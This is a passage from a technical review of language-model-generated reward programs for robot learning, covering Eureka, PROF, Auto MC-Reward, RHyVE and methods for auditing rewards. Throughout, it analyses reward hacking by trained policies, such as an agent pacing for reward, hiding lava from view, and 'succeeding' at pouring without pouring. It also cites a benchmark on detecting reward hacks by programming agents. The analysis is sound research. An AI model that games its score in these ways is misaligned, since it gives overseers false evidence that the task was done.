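*A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation* (Patel, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes IKER, a system that starts from images taken by cameras that also measure depth. IKER marks numbered points on the objects, such as four on a shoe and several on a shoe rack. GPT-4o receives the marked image and writes code that calculates where the points should go. It has to infer which points belong to which object.

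The researchers wrote the rest of the reward as a fixed weighted sum, with terms for moving the gripper to the object and the points to their targets. GPT-4o therefore has less freedom than the language model in Eureka. The system then rebuilds the scene in Isaac Gym, trains a policy there in about five minutes and runs it on the real robot.

Patel and colleagues compared keypoints with object poses, which give an object's position as three coordinates and its orientation as three angles. The table shows average success rates over four tasks with shoes and books.

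| Targets set by | Keypoints, simulated | Poses, simulated | Keypoints, real | Poses, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89% | 89% | 78% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 32% | 65% | 25% |

The format made almost no difference when people set the targets, so the learning algorithm could use either format. GPT-4o did far better with points, perhaps because it could place one point relative to another without calculating angles. How a simulator presents a quantity can therefore affect a language model's performance as much as whether it exposes the quantity at all.

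IKER still depends on estimates of the objects' positions. People first film each object from all sides to make a 3D model, and a vision system then tracks the object while the policy runs. In *Code as Reward*, Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) avoid the need for object positions by having a vision-language model write code that scores images directly. Running this code takes much less computation than asking the model to judge every image. They report that the code's rewards trained some policies better than the original sparse rewards did.

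Video can also guide the writing of the reward. SDS starts with a video of the desired gait, while *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses video of the trained policy for feedback. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro describes the policy's mistakes from the video, and GPT-4o rewrites the reward. The policies had an average success rate of 93.73 per cent on four ManiSkill2 tasks. Gemini's feedback replaces that of the person who watched the policies in Text2Reward, but the reward code still needs simulator state. It gets object poses and collisions through functions that the researchers supplied.

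### Learning from recordings

Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, search for a reward without running a simulator. They have a set of recorded attempts without rewards, and one recording by an expert. GPT-4o reads the task and a full definition of the observations and actions, then writes five reward programs. Each program gets the score

S = ½ × (share of recorded attempts that earn no more than the expert) + ½ × (share of noisy copies of the expert's recording that earn less than the expert).

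PROF makes 10,000 copies of the expert's observations and actions, adding small random changes to them. Both comparisons raise the expert's total reward by 1 per cent if it is positive, to allow for other recordings that are equally good. GPT-4o compares the best and worst programs and uses its criticisms to write five new ones. After one or two rounds of revision, the best program assigns rewards to the recorded attempts, and the learning algorithm IQL trains a policy on them.

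On nine sets of MuJoCo recordings, the policies scored 724.8 in total, compared with 692.4 for IQL trained on the original rewards. On six sets from AntMaze, in which a simulated ant finds its way through a maze, the average improvement was 8.6 per cent. However, Sun and colleagues picked the expert recording by its total under the original rewards, so they still partly relied on those rewards. They also reported results after one round of revision for MuJoCo and two for AntMaze, the numbers that worked best.

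The score S also has a weakness. A program that gives a reward of 1 for every step, whatever the robot does, gets a perfect score if the expert's recording is at least as long as the others. The noisy copies get the same total reward as the expert, which counts as less because of the 1 per cent margin, and no other recording can get more. Such a program gives no information about how to do the task, so PROF relies on GPT-4o to propose sensible programs in the first place.

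### Memorised rewards

A language model may also know a simulator from its training data. Ma and colleagues thought this unlikely for Eureka's 29 tasks, given that GPT-4's training data ends in September 2021. Their argument does not cover the MuJoCo test, which uses a humanoid from OpenAI Gym, a collection published in 2016. GPT-4 may well have seen the humanoid's official reward. The same doubt applies to PROF's MuJoCo results with GPT-4o.

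With the models researchers used in 2026, the argument no longer holds for the main benchmarks either. Isaac Gym has been public since 2021 and the two-handed benchmark since 2022, and both include human-written rewards. Liu and colleagues tested MLREF on these benchmarks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Chang and colleagues tested R²E on them with Qwen3-Max. Ma and colleagues also committed to publishing Eureka's generated rewards, so a newer model may have been trained on those too.

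A model that could have seen a reward didn't necessarily copy it. Ma and colleagues tested for copying by calculating both the Eureka reward and the human-written reward at every step of a training run. On the Isaac Gym tasks, most pairs were weakly correlated, and a few were negatively correlated. This makes outright copying unlikely, but a model that remembered which variables to use and combined them in a new way might also produce a low correlation.

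Another approach is to compare the generated code with public versions. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) found that a generated program for the pole-balancing task contained constants from public versions, although its logic was different. In the renaming experiment with world models, the output still mentioned MiniGrid in 48 of 50 Pinductor runs. The models apparently recognised the benchmark without its usual labels, so renaming may not prevent recall. However, mentioning MiniGrid does not show that a model used what it remembered.

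Memorisation is a bigger problem for claims about beating human experts than for comparisons between search methods. If Eureka and RF-Agent use the same language model, both can benefit from what it has memorised. But if the model has memorised a good reward, either method may need little searching, which would make the two look more alike than they would on an unfamiliar task.

New tasks, such as the two that Gao and colleagues invented for the ant, are a better test. If the tasks were new, the model can't have memorised complete rewards for them. It could still have remembered useful terms for the ant, such as penalties for effort, because the robot and its simulator were familiar.

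## How trained policies exploit generated rewards

Even a language model that understands every variable in a simulator can write a reward that a policy satisfies in an unwanted way. What happens next depends on where the gap lies:

- *Between the reward program and the task score.* The policy earns a high reward but a low F, so a search like Eureka's discards the program.
- *Between the task score and the task.* The policy gets a high F without doing what people wanted, so the search keeps the program and builds on it.
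- *Between the simulator and the real robot.* The policy does the task in simulation, with a high reward and a high F, but its movements fail on hardware.

### High reward, low task score

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, had GPT-4 write rewards for the video game Minecraft. In their main task, an agent starts deep underground and has up to 60,000 steps to get within two metres of a diamond. Lava can kill it on the way. GPT-4 writes one function for reaching the goal or dying and another for progress, and only their signs count:

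R = sgn(sparse) + 0.1 · sgn(dense)

GPT-4 therefore never has to choose weights, but the agent still found exploits. When one program rewarded movement, the agent walked back and forth. The formula helps explain why. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that earns 0.1 at every step collects about 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 in total, while reaching the diamond adds a one-time reward of 1. GPT-4, given a separate prompt to analyse failed attempts, identified the pacing, and the next program rewarded the agent for visiting new places.

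A later repair created a new exploit. The agent kept dying in lava, so GPT-4 added a penalty for having lava in view. The agent then looked up or down until the lava was out of sight, and could no longer explore. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had described the same behaviour in a hypothetical cleaning robot that closes its eyes because it is rewarded for not seeing any mess. GPT-4's next program limited how far the agent could look up or down, and the agent learned to turn left or right and continue its search.

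The agent still gains by getting lava out of view. The repair works because turning sideways also changes where the agent walks. A more direct repair would penalise being close to lava even when the agent cannot see it. Li and colleagues gave the reward function only the visible blocks, but some other Minecraft agents read the surrounding blocks directly from the game. A reward program could also read those blocks during training without giving the policy that information.

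The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues that every added shaping term gives the policy something more to exploit. The lava penalty fits this claim, but Li and colleagues present it as a single example and don't count how often such exploits occurred.

The robot in Text2Reward that did not release a cube had the same kind of problem. A person noticed the fault on video, and the researchers measured how much fixing it helped.

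When F is sound, Eureka's search filters out programs that lead to bad policies, but it doesn't filter out faulty code. Ma and colleagues print a program for turning an object in the Shadow Hand that scored 1.45, well above the human-written reward's 1. Its orientation term is, in simplified form:

```python
q = dot(object_rot, goal_rot)     # 1 or -1 if aligned, 0 if half a turn apart
rot_reward = exp(-0.5 * min(q, 1 - q))
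```

Two quaternions with opposite signs describe the same orientation, so q can be 1 or −1 when the object is aligned with its target. If q is 1, the reward term is 1.00, the same as when the object is half a turn away. At a quarter turn, the term can be only 0.86. It rises steadily as the object approaches the target only when q is negative, reaching 1.65 at alignment. The policy may have learned mainly from the fixed success bonus that Eureka adds to its rewards.

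This program's reward has a correlation of −0.26 with the human-written one. Ma and colleagues cite it as an example of Eureka discovering design principles that run counter to human intuition. A simpler explanation is that the program contains a bug that did little harm.

### A task score that measures the wrong thing

One of Eureka's two-handed tasks, Kettle, asks the robot to hold a kettle in one hand and a bucket in the other, and to pour water from the kettle into the bucket. The score is

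F = 1 if |bucket − kettle spout| < 0.05, otherwise 0.

The distance is in metres. The formula contains neither the kettle's tilt nor the amount of water in the bucket.

The human-written reward for this task already had a fault of the first type. Its spout term, which applies only while both hands are close to their handles, is 0.5 − 2d, where d is the distance from the spout to the bucket's handle. The term is negative when d is more than 25 centimetres, so a robot with the spout further away than that lost reward as soon as its left hand came close enough to switch the term on. This may be why the left hand hovered around the distance at which the term switches on during training.

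GPT-4's revision kept the condition but reduced this penalty for getting close, so that the term turns negative only beyond 50 centimetres:

```python
spout = 0
if right_hand_dist < 0.7 and left_hand_dist < 0.7:
    spout = 1 - 2 * distance(bucket_handle, kettle_spout)
right = 1 - exp(-0.1 * right_hand_dist)
left  = 1 - exp(-0.1 * left_hand_dist)
reward = 5 * spout - 3 * right - 2 * left
```

When the spout is 30 centimetres away and both hands are close, the revised spout term adds 2 to the reward instead of subtracting 0.1. This revision raised the success rate from 11 to 91 per cent.

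But the new program doesn't include tilt or water either. A robot that holds the kettle level with its spout at the bucket's handle gets the full 5 points for the spout term. Tilting the kettle adds nothing, and reduces the reward by 0.5 per step if it moves the spout 5 centimetres away. So the policy has no incentive to pour and may have a small incentive not to. The 91 per cent is the share of attempts in which the spout came close enough, so it doesn't measure whether any water reached the bucket.

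The search can't correct this. Suppose one program trains a policy that pours in 80 per cent of attempts, and another trains a policy that holds a level kettle beside the bucket in 91 per cent. Eureka would select the second program and ask GPT-4 to improve it. GPT-4's prompt includes the instruction to pour, but the reward reflection counts attempts without pouring as successes. The fix has to be made in F. According to the task description, small balls stand in for the water, so a better F could measure the share of balls that end up in the bucket.

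Other tasks in the same benchmark have similar gaps. The last column of this table is inferred from the published formulas, not from observed policies.

| Task | What the description asks for | What F requires | What might also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraspAndPlace | Put an object in a bucket | Object within 20 cm of the bucket | Object held above or beside the bucket |
| BottleCap | Open a bottle without dropping the cap | A distance of more than 3 cm, apparently from cap to bottle | Cap on the floor |
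| SwingCup | Swing a cup with both hands | Cup within 45 degrees of its target | Cup turned with one hand |
| PushBlock | Push two blocks to their goals | Both blocks near their goals | Left block alone, for half credit |

In PushBlock, pushing only the right block earns no credit, although the task is symmetrical.

A search can also weaken a part of the reward that F leaves out. In CatchUnderarm, one hand throws an object to the other. The human-written reward depends on the object's distance from its target, d, and on its rotation away from a target orientation, θ. F requires only that d is below 3 centimetres. GPT-4 revised the reward as follows:

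- Human-written: exp(−10d) · exp(−0.2θ)
- GPT-4: exp(−12.5d) · exp(−0.1θ)

GPT-4 wrote that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance part unchanged, but it halved the weight on rotation and increased the weight on distance. The success rate rose from 33 to 64 per cent.

Little was lost in this case, because with the human-written reward the object's average rotation error had stayed near 2.2 radians throughout training, about what random orientations would give. But this search would not help someone who needed the object to arrive the right way up, because it improves only what F measures.

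### Running, hopping and cutting across paths

The fitness function F for the running humanoid is forward speed, which a robot can achieve without running. In Ma and colleagues' test with human feedback, GPT-4 wrote one reward program per round.

| Round | Main terms or changes | What the person reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward speed, with penalties for energy use, joint limits and falling | Forward squat jumps |
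| 2 | Rewards for alternating legs and an upright torso, penalty for jumping | A "duck walk" with a very low torso |
| 3 | More reward for an upright torso, reward for height, penalty for a low torso | Hopping on one foot |
| 4 | Penalties for uneven leg use and fast rotation | The penalty for a low torso had disappeared |
| 5 | Penalty for a low torso restored | |

The code helps explain two of these gaits. In round 2, the reward for an upright torso measured only tilt, so a crouching robot with a vertical torso could earn all of it. The penalty for jumping was this:

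```python
feet_off_ground = torch.sum(obs_buf[:, 54:56] == 0)
reward -= feet_off_ground
```

In the simulator's code, entries 54 and 55 of the observation are the forces at two joints, and the force sensor readings are entries 75 to 86. The sum also runs over all the simulated robots, so each robot gets the same deduction regardless of what its own feet are doing. GPT-4 kept this term in round 3, when the robot hopped on one foot.

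A person found every one of these faults, first by watching the robot and then by noticing a change in the reward program. The exchange led to the gait that most viewers preferred, but one conversation can't show how often generated rewards lead to strange gaits.

For navigation there are counts. Zhao and colleagues compared four rewards for a robot crossing a crowd, using success, collisions and timeouts as their main measures. A secondary measure was how much the robot intruded on the paths that people were about to take. These are the results for the version of the test without randomised human behaviour:

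| Reward | Success | Collisions | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written (CrowdNav++) | 94.0% | 4.9% | 3.1 |
| Eureka | 92.7% | 5.9% | 7.7 |
| CARD | 94.3% | 4.7% | 7.5 |
| EvoNav | 95.6% | 4.0% | 8.9 |

All three generated rewards more than doubled the intrusion, and the policy with the highest success rate intruded the most. A robot that cuts across people's paths without hitting them can succeed on all three main measures. One would expect this behavior if the search gives little weight to people's comfort, though the policies may not be exploiting a loophole in any single reward term. The obvious fix would be to give intrusion more weight in the score.

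### Success in simulation, failure on the robot

Plain Eureka produced a dragging gait that earned a high reward and a high task score in simulation but made the real quadruped fall on its face. The search had no information that could have exposed the problem. Language to Rewards similarly produced movements too fast for real hardware.

Eureka's cabinet reward with the score of 11.98 shows how such a problem can arise. In simplified form, it is:

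```python
grasp  = 1 / (1 + 20 * distance(gripper, handle))
finger = exp(-20 * (left_finger_dist + right_finger_dist))
opening = exp(20 * drawer_position)
reward = grasp + finger + opening
```

The first two terms add up to at most 2. The opening term is 7.4 when the drawer is open 10 centimetres and about 2,440 at 39 centimetres, which F counts as a success. So once the drawer has moved a little, how the robot grips the handle has almost no effect on the reward. The reward also has no term that discourages high force or speed, and opening the drawer sooner gives the policy more steps at the highest reward.

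A simulated handle doesn't break, so a policy could earn a high reward in simulation by yanking the drawer open. A real robot arm that did the same could damage the cabinet or itself. This risk is inferred from the code rather than from a reported accident.

Domain randomisation can catch some of these policies, such as one that relies on a single exact value of friction. It won't catch damage that the simulator doesn't model. To guard against that damage, the designer has to add limits on force and speed or test carefully on hardware.

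### Reviewing the code and the failures

Auto MC-Reward uses GPT-4 to look for faults, as a *critic* before training and as a *trajectory analyser* afterwards. The critic checks each new reward program for errors, and checks whether the code does what its comments describe and takes the game's rules into account. It can send a program back up to three times. The trajectory analyser reads records of ten failed attempts, suggests why they failed and passes its advice to the reward designer.

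The table shows results for the diamond task. The agent first learned from recorded play, so its performance before training with generated rewards is a useful baseline.

| Method | Success | Deaths | Escapes from lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent before reinforcement learning | 38.9% | 55.6% | 46.8% |
| Designer alone | 35.1% | 58.2% | 30.4% |
| Designer and critic | 40.5% | 49.3% | 40.7% |
| Designer and analyser | 43.1% | 47.8% | 64.8% |
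| All three | 45.2% | 45.2% | 70.0% |

Without either check, training with the generated reward made the agent worse. Both checks helped, and the analyser helped more, especially with lava. The results come without error ranges, so the small difference between 43.1 and 45.2 per cent could be chance.

An agent trained on the sparse reward succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts and died in only 1.5 per cent, because it mostly stayed stuck in one place. If Li and colleagues had used survival as the task score, this agent would easily have scored highest.

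The critic is suited to catching mistakes in the program's text. Li and colleagues give the example of a penalty for "magma" that never applies because the game calls it "lava". The critic is less likely to catch the reward for movement or the penalty for visible lava. In both cases the code does what its comments describe, and the problem appears only once a policy has learned to exploit it.

The analyser can detect such behaviour only in the last 32 steps of each attempt, which is 1.6 seconds of play at 20 steps per second. Breaking a single block typically takes 60 steps. The last 32 steps were enough to detect pacing or a death in lava, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that they are too few to reveal slower failures, such as circling around lava or never exploring new areas.

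A more basic limit is that the analyser examines only attempts that count as failures. An analyser of this kind would never examine an attempt in which the robot holds a level kettle beside the bucket, because that counts as a success.

Language models can also overlook exploits that they are shown. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, using 517 synthetic records of programming agents, 249 of them harmless. Three software engineers had checked the records. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45 per cent on detection (macro F1) when judging each record alone and 63 per cent when it could compare several.

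The models were worse at recognising exploits that showed only in the meaning of the work than those visible in the form of the code. They did better when a larger share of the records they compared were harmless. These results are about programming, and newer models may do better. But they suggest that a system like Auto MC-Reward could make a simple change and show its analyser some successful attempts alongside the failures. That might also help it notice an error in the task score.

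### Comparing rewards at the policy's current level

Another approach is to test rewards against what the policy can already do. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *RHYVE* that a generated reward is only a hypothesis and that its usefulness can change during training. A reward with generous partial credit may help an unskilled policy but mislead a more skilled one, while a reward close to the real task may give an unskilled policy too little to learn from.

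RHyVE pauses training at a few points and copies the learner, including its policy and the state of its learning algorithm. It trains each copy briefly with a different reward, then ranks the resulting policies by task score. Since all copies start from the same point, differences in earlier experience can't affect the comparison. RHyVE uses a ranking only if the winner has a clear lead and wins again when the test is repeated. It then chooses whether to use one reward throughout training or switch from one to another. If the rankings remain unclear, it avoids switching.

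On the cabinet task, early rankings were unstable or favoured the reward with more partial credit. Later, a reward closer to the task won consistently. Wu and colleagues then compared several schedules, using three hand-written rewards and eight training runs per schedule:

| Schedule | Peak success | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Task-like reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training equal to the cost of the comparisons | 0.339 | 0.019 |
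| Short warm-up with the easier reward, then the task-like one | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Warm-up twice as long | 0.233 | 0.089 |

Extra training accounts for much of the gain in peak success but hardly any of the gain in final success. Results also varied widely between runs.

With generated rewards, the short warm-up raised peak success from 0.211 to 0.639 for one set of candidates and from 0.145 to 0.207 for another. Wu and colleagues also chose schedules on one group of runs and tested them on five others. With the chosen schedules, the first set reached 0.800. For the second, the paper reports 0.298 in one table and 0.125 in another, so it is unclear whether choosing schedules this way helped. Every method failed on a harder task, stacking cubes, so their results could not be ranked.

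The gap between peak and final success matters for Eureka too, because Eureka scores each program by the highest F its policy reaches at any point in training. If a policy learns the task midway through training and then finds a loophole, the program keeps the earlier score. Recording the final score as well would reveal the decline, though Wu and colleagues don't show that loopholes caused the declines in their tests.

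RHyVE can reject a reward that lowers the task score during the short test. It would miss an exploit that takes longer to learn or requires a more skilled policy. It also selects rewards by task score, so in the kettle task it would choose the reward whose policy brought the spout to the bucket most reliably.

### Checking rewards on recorded behaviour

EvoNav's first stage checks whether a reward ranks recorded attempts correctly, without any training. *CriticHack* (2026) provides evidence that a reward can pass this kind of test and still cause problems, although its rewards are learned models, not programs, and they judge camera images.

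In one task, a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training with a learned reward model called Robometer made it open both the correct drawer and the wrong drawer more often. The two usual checks missed this problem, because the reward model could still separate successful attempts from failed ones and the success rate was rising. Training with the simulator's signal for task completion raised the success rate without making the robot open the wrong drawer more often. The same problem occurred on a physical robot trained with Robometer.

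Generated reward programs could have this problem too, for example if a program rewards opening any drawer. If the search measured only the success rate, the program would appear to be an improvement. Counting each kind of failure separately, such as how often the robot opens the wrong drawer, would reveal the problem while the success rate is still rising.

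## Whether reward code is easier to inspect than a learned reward model

Reward programs and learned reward models can both encourage unwanted behaviour, but researchers who generate rewards as code argue that people can at least see what the code rewards. Ma and colleagues call Eureka's output "white-box reward code" and contrast it with the black-box rewards of inverse reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues write that code makes EvoNav's rewards easier to interpret because it defines each component explicitly. *GRACE* (2025), in which a language model infers reward code from an expert's demonstrations, describes such code as "inherently interpretable and verifiable".

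The Eureka paper supports its claim with printed examples, not with a test of readers. No published study appears to have given people a reward program and a learned reward model for the same task and compared how well they could inspect each. The claim also combines several abilities:

- *reading the terms*, to find out what the reward pays for
- *editing a term* without disturbing the others
- *computing the reward* for a chosen state
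- *predicting the behaviour* of a policy trained with the reward

Reward code is clearly easier to read and edit than a learned reward model, and it has a smaller advantage in computing. There is little evidence that it helps much with prediction.

### Reading the terms

A person who reads the generated reward code for pouring from a kettle can see that it has no term for tilt. A neural network has no list of terms, so to find the same gap in a learned reward model, the person would have to think of tilt, vary it and see whether the model's output changes.

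Ma and colleagues illustrate the readability of their rewards with PushBlock, the task in which two hands push two blocks to their goals. The human-written function has 39 inputs and several lines that someone disabled but never deleted. (It also counts successes and decides when an attempt ends.) Eureka's program has five inputs, and Ma and colleagues call it "clean and interpretable". In simplified form, it is:

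```python
left   = exp(-0.5 * distance(object_pos, left_goal_pos))
right  = exp(-0.5 * distance(object_pos, right_goal_pos))
hand_l = exp(-0.1 * distance(object_pos, left_hand_pos))
hand_r = exp(-0.1 * distance(object_pos, right_hand_pos))
reward = 0.25 * (left + right + hand_l + hand_r)
```

The program is easy to read, and a reader can spot a likely mistake in it. It uses a single position, `object_pos`, and rewards the same object for being near both goals. The human-written reward compares the left block with the left goal and the right block with the right goal. Ma and colleagues don't mention this difference and report no score for the program, so it is unclear how much harm the difference did.

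Part of the difference between generated and human-written reward code comes from tidying up. Before Ma and colleagues gave human-written rewards to GPT-4 for revision, they removed the unused variables and settings, which left the reward for catching an object only a few lines long. Field and colleagues treat fewer variables and lines as a sign of better interpretability, but they compare generated code with human-written code, not with learned reward models, and they didn't test interpretability with readers.

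### Two programs for turning an object

Two Eureka programs for turning an object in the Shadow Hand, both discussed earlier, show how much a reader can miss. The first, called the spin program here, penalizes fast spinning. The second, called the fingertip program, has a faulty orientation term.

When the spin w is above 5, the spin program's penalty is exp(−10(w − 5)), which shrinks as the spin increases. The next table compares it with a penalty that grows with the spin, 1 − exp(−10(w − 5)).

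| Spin | Printed penalty | Penalty that grows with speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.01 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 5.1 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 5.5 | 0.007 | 0.99 |

As printed, the penalty forms a narrow barrier just above 5, so it discourages higher speeds only for a hand that is turning the object slowly.

The same mistake occurs in a third program, which Ma and colleagues use early in their paper to show how Eureka improves a reward. The penalty starts at a spin of 0.5 and again shrinks as the spin increases. The comment above it reads "Angular velocity penalty", which is so clear that a reader may not check the formula. Ma and colleagues may not have noticed the mistake either.

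The orientation terms have a fault that is harder to see. Every orientation has two quaternions, which differ only in sign. For a turn by an angle θ, one of the four numbers in a quaternion is cos(θ/2), and the other three give the axis of the turn, scaled by sin(θ/2). Adding 360 degrees to θ leaves the object's orientation unchanged but reverses the sign of all four numbers.

To compare two orientations, a program can multiply their quaternions number by number and add up the results. This dot product equals cos(θ/2) or −cos(θ/2), where θ is now the angle between the two orientations. Correct code ignores the sign, but neither program does:

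```python
# Spin program
rotation = exp(-20 * abs(dot - 1) / 2)

# Fingertip program
q = min(dot, 1 - dot)
rotation = exp(-0.5 * q)
```

| Error in orientation | Spin program, dot ≥ 0 | Spin program, dot ≤ 0 | Fingertip program, dot ≥ 0 | Fingertip program, dot ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| Quarter turn | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 1.42 |
| Half turn | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

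In the spin program, a perfectly aligned object gets either the full reward or almost none, depending on the sign. This may be one reason, besides the moving targets, that the term's average never rose above 0.36 in training. In the fingertip program, GPT-4 wrote in a comment that `q` ranges from 0 to 1, but it actually ranges from −1 to 0.5.

The fingertip program has another fault in the part that gave it its name here:

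```python
close   = 1 if dist < 0.1 else 0          # for each of the five fingertips
fingers = mean(exp(-10 * dist * close))
penalty = 0 if all_five_close else 0.5
reward  = rotation * fingers - penalty
```

For a fingertip more than 10 centimetres from the object's centre, `close` is 0 and the exponential is 1, its highest value. If `rotation` is 1, the hand earns 0.41 per step with all five fingertips 9 centimetres away, but 0.50 with all five beyond 10 centimetres, despite the penalty.

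Finding these faults takes arithmetic and some knowledge of quaternions as well as reading, but the code makes the arithmetic possible. If a neural network treated the two signs of a quaternion differently, a person would have to suspect the problem before testing for it.

### Editing a term

Once someone finds the fault in the spin penalty, they can correct it by changing one line. An ordinary neural network has no single line or weight that corresponds to "penalise fast spinning", so the usual remedy is to collect more judgements and retrain it, which can also change its output for unrelated states.

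This advantage is smaller when a language model makes the edits, because it may rewrite the whole program. In a test by Ma and colleagues, a person gave GPT-4 feedback on how a simulated humanoid ran. In round 4, the person noticed that GPT-4 had dropped a penalty for a low torso, and asked for it back. The printed programs show that GPT-4 had also dropped the reward for torso height in the same revision. The person didn't mention this, and the final program still lacks that reward. An automatic comparison of the two versions would have listed both deletions.

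Terms can also affect one another. In the final program for the humanoid, a reward of −1 replaces the other terms' contributions on any step where the body rotates fast, unless the robot has fallen. Doubling the reward for speed would not change the total on those steps. So a term can be easy to edit even when the effect of the edit depends on code further down.

### Computing the reward for a chosen state

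A learned reward model is nearly as easy to test on a given state as reward code, since both take a state and return a number. If the model takes camera images, a person has to photograph or render the state first, but reward code can take preparation too, because it may need dozens of simulator values in the right format.

A person can also sometimes work out from code how the reward behaves across a whole range of states. Setting exp(−10d) = 0.5 shows that the fingertip program, with `rotation` at 1, gives a higher reward when all five fingertips are far away than when all five are the same distance away, anywhere between about 7 and 10 centimetres. Someone inspecting a neural network would normally test many distances and might miss a narrow exception.

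Some of the most useful audits need only the total reward for a few attempts. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight sanity checks for reward functions:

1. Does the reward include shaping that could change which policy is best?
2. Does it rank attempts differently from people when people agree?
3. Does it accept more risk than people would?
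4. Does it encourage an undesirable pattern seen in trained policies?
5. Does it leave out an outcome that matters?
6. Does it count the same outcome twice?
7. Did the designers tune it by trial and error?
8. Is the description of the task incomplete?

Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw in the reward, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

Knox and colleagues tried the checks on rewards from 19 publications about self-driving cars. They studied ten in detail, and for nine of those they could calculate the total reward for a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes, and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave crashing a higher total than staying parked.

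Readable reward code helps a reviewer only if they have all of it. Knox and colleagues studied hand-written formulas from published work, and anyone with the details could have done the calculation. But only one of the ten papers described its task completely, so they had to ask for the information missing from the other nine.

The check on risk adds a third case, a successful trip. It asks how likely success must be before the reward treats driving as equal to staying parked. With G for the total reward of a trip and p for the probability of success, the condition is

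G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

If success gives 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, then p is 5/6. This reward would favour driving even if the car crashed on one trip in seven. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimates, none of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The most cautious one accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where such a standard doesn't apply.)

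Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison of rankings into a score. A person ranks some attempts, and the reward function ranks them by total discounted reward. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* is

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs that both rank in the same order and Q the number they rank in opposite orders. X counts pairs that are tied only under the reward, and Y counts pairs that are tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 means the reverse order.

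Their example uses the same rewards of 10, 0 and −50, and adds a driver who crashes on 10 per cent of trips. That driver earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car, which earns 0, although most people would prefer the parked car. The reward and people's preferences agree on the other five of the six pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

The coefficient uses only the total rewards, so it works for both code and neural networks. Knox and colleagues also say their checks could partly evaluate learned rewards. Both methods depend on someone choosing revealing attempts. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, found no comprehensive method for validating rewards other than the eight checks. It describes some of them, such as checking whether a reward accidentally encourages bad behaviour,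 as impractical to do by hand in complex settings.

### Predicting the trained behaviour

A reviewer who understood the fingertip program would probably have rejected it, but its normalised score was 1.45, perhaps because of Eureka's success bonus, which is not part of the printed function. A reviewer reading quickly would accept the spin program, which also did well despite its faulty penalty.

These two programs both came from a search that favours high scores, so they are too small and too selective a sample to estimate how often a reader's prediction would be wrong. But they show that a reader may understand the code correctly and still be unable to predict what the policy will learn, since that also depends on the bonus, the learning algorithm and the states the policy visits.

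Muslimani and colleagues tested something close to this ability with 11 people who had done research in reinforcement learning, using a version of Hungry Thirsty, the grid world from Booth and colleagues' study. Participants saw a ranking of 12 attempts, with videos, and then chose between two reward functions in each of four rounds. The researchers counted a choice as successful if agents trained with the chosen reward scored higher on the task. They averaged the results over three learning algorithms and a range of settings.

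| Information shown | Successful choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the alignment coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

With the reward functions alone, 55 per cent of participants did no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Three participants made no mistakes even without the coefficient, so some experts can do the task, at least for a small grid world. But one of the three still wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

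The study probably makes reading reward code look worse than it is in general, because the researchers chose pairs likely to mislead people, such as rewards on different scales. It also favours the coefficient, because the expert's ranking came from the same task score that decided which answers were right, so the coefficient was a strong hint. Real experts may rank attempts less consistently.

Even so, the rewards in this study were far simpler than most robot rewards, and reading them gave only a modest advantage over guessing. The study didn't include a learned reward model, so it can't show whether people would do worse with one.

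### Comparing a generated reward with a trusted one

A reviewer could check whether a generated reward behaves like a trusted human-written reward without reading the code. Ma and colleagues' test for copied rewards shows why this is risky. The test measured the Pearson correlation between the two rewards over every step of a training run. This correlation is 1 if the rewards rise and fall in proportion and −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises.

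Most of the generated rewards outperformed the human-written ones despite correlating only weakly with them, and the correlations tended to be lower on harder tasks. Ma and colleagues suggest that human-written rewards for hard tasks are further from the best possible, leaving more room for improvement. The correlation was −0.26 for the fingertip program and −0.30 for the cabinet program that scored 11.98. A reviewer who rejected every reward with a low correlation would have rejected many of Eureka's best ones.

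The correlation can also be misleading because it compares rewards at single steps, while the learner is trained to maximise the total. In this invented example, a robot needs three steps to reach its goal. The second row adds a shaping term of the safe kind described in the first section. The measure of progress Φ goes from 0 to 5 to 10 and back to 0 at the end, and there is no discounting.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
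|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse reward with shaping | 5 | 5 | −9 | 1 |

The correlation between the two rows is −1. But if Φ is 0 at the beginning and end of every attempt, each attempt has the same total under both rewards, so they rank policies the same way. A negative correlation therefore need not mean that two rewards rank policies differently, though nothing suggests that Eureka's negative correlations have this cause.

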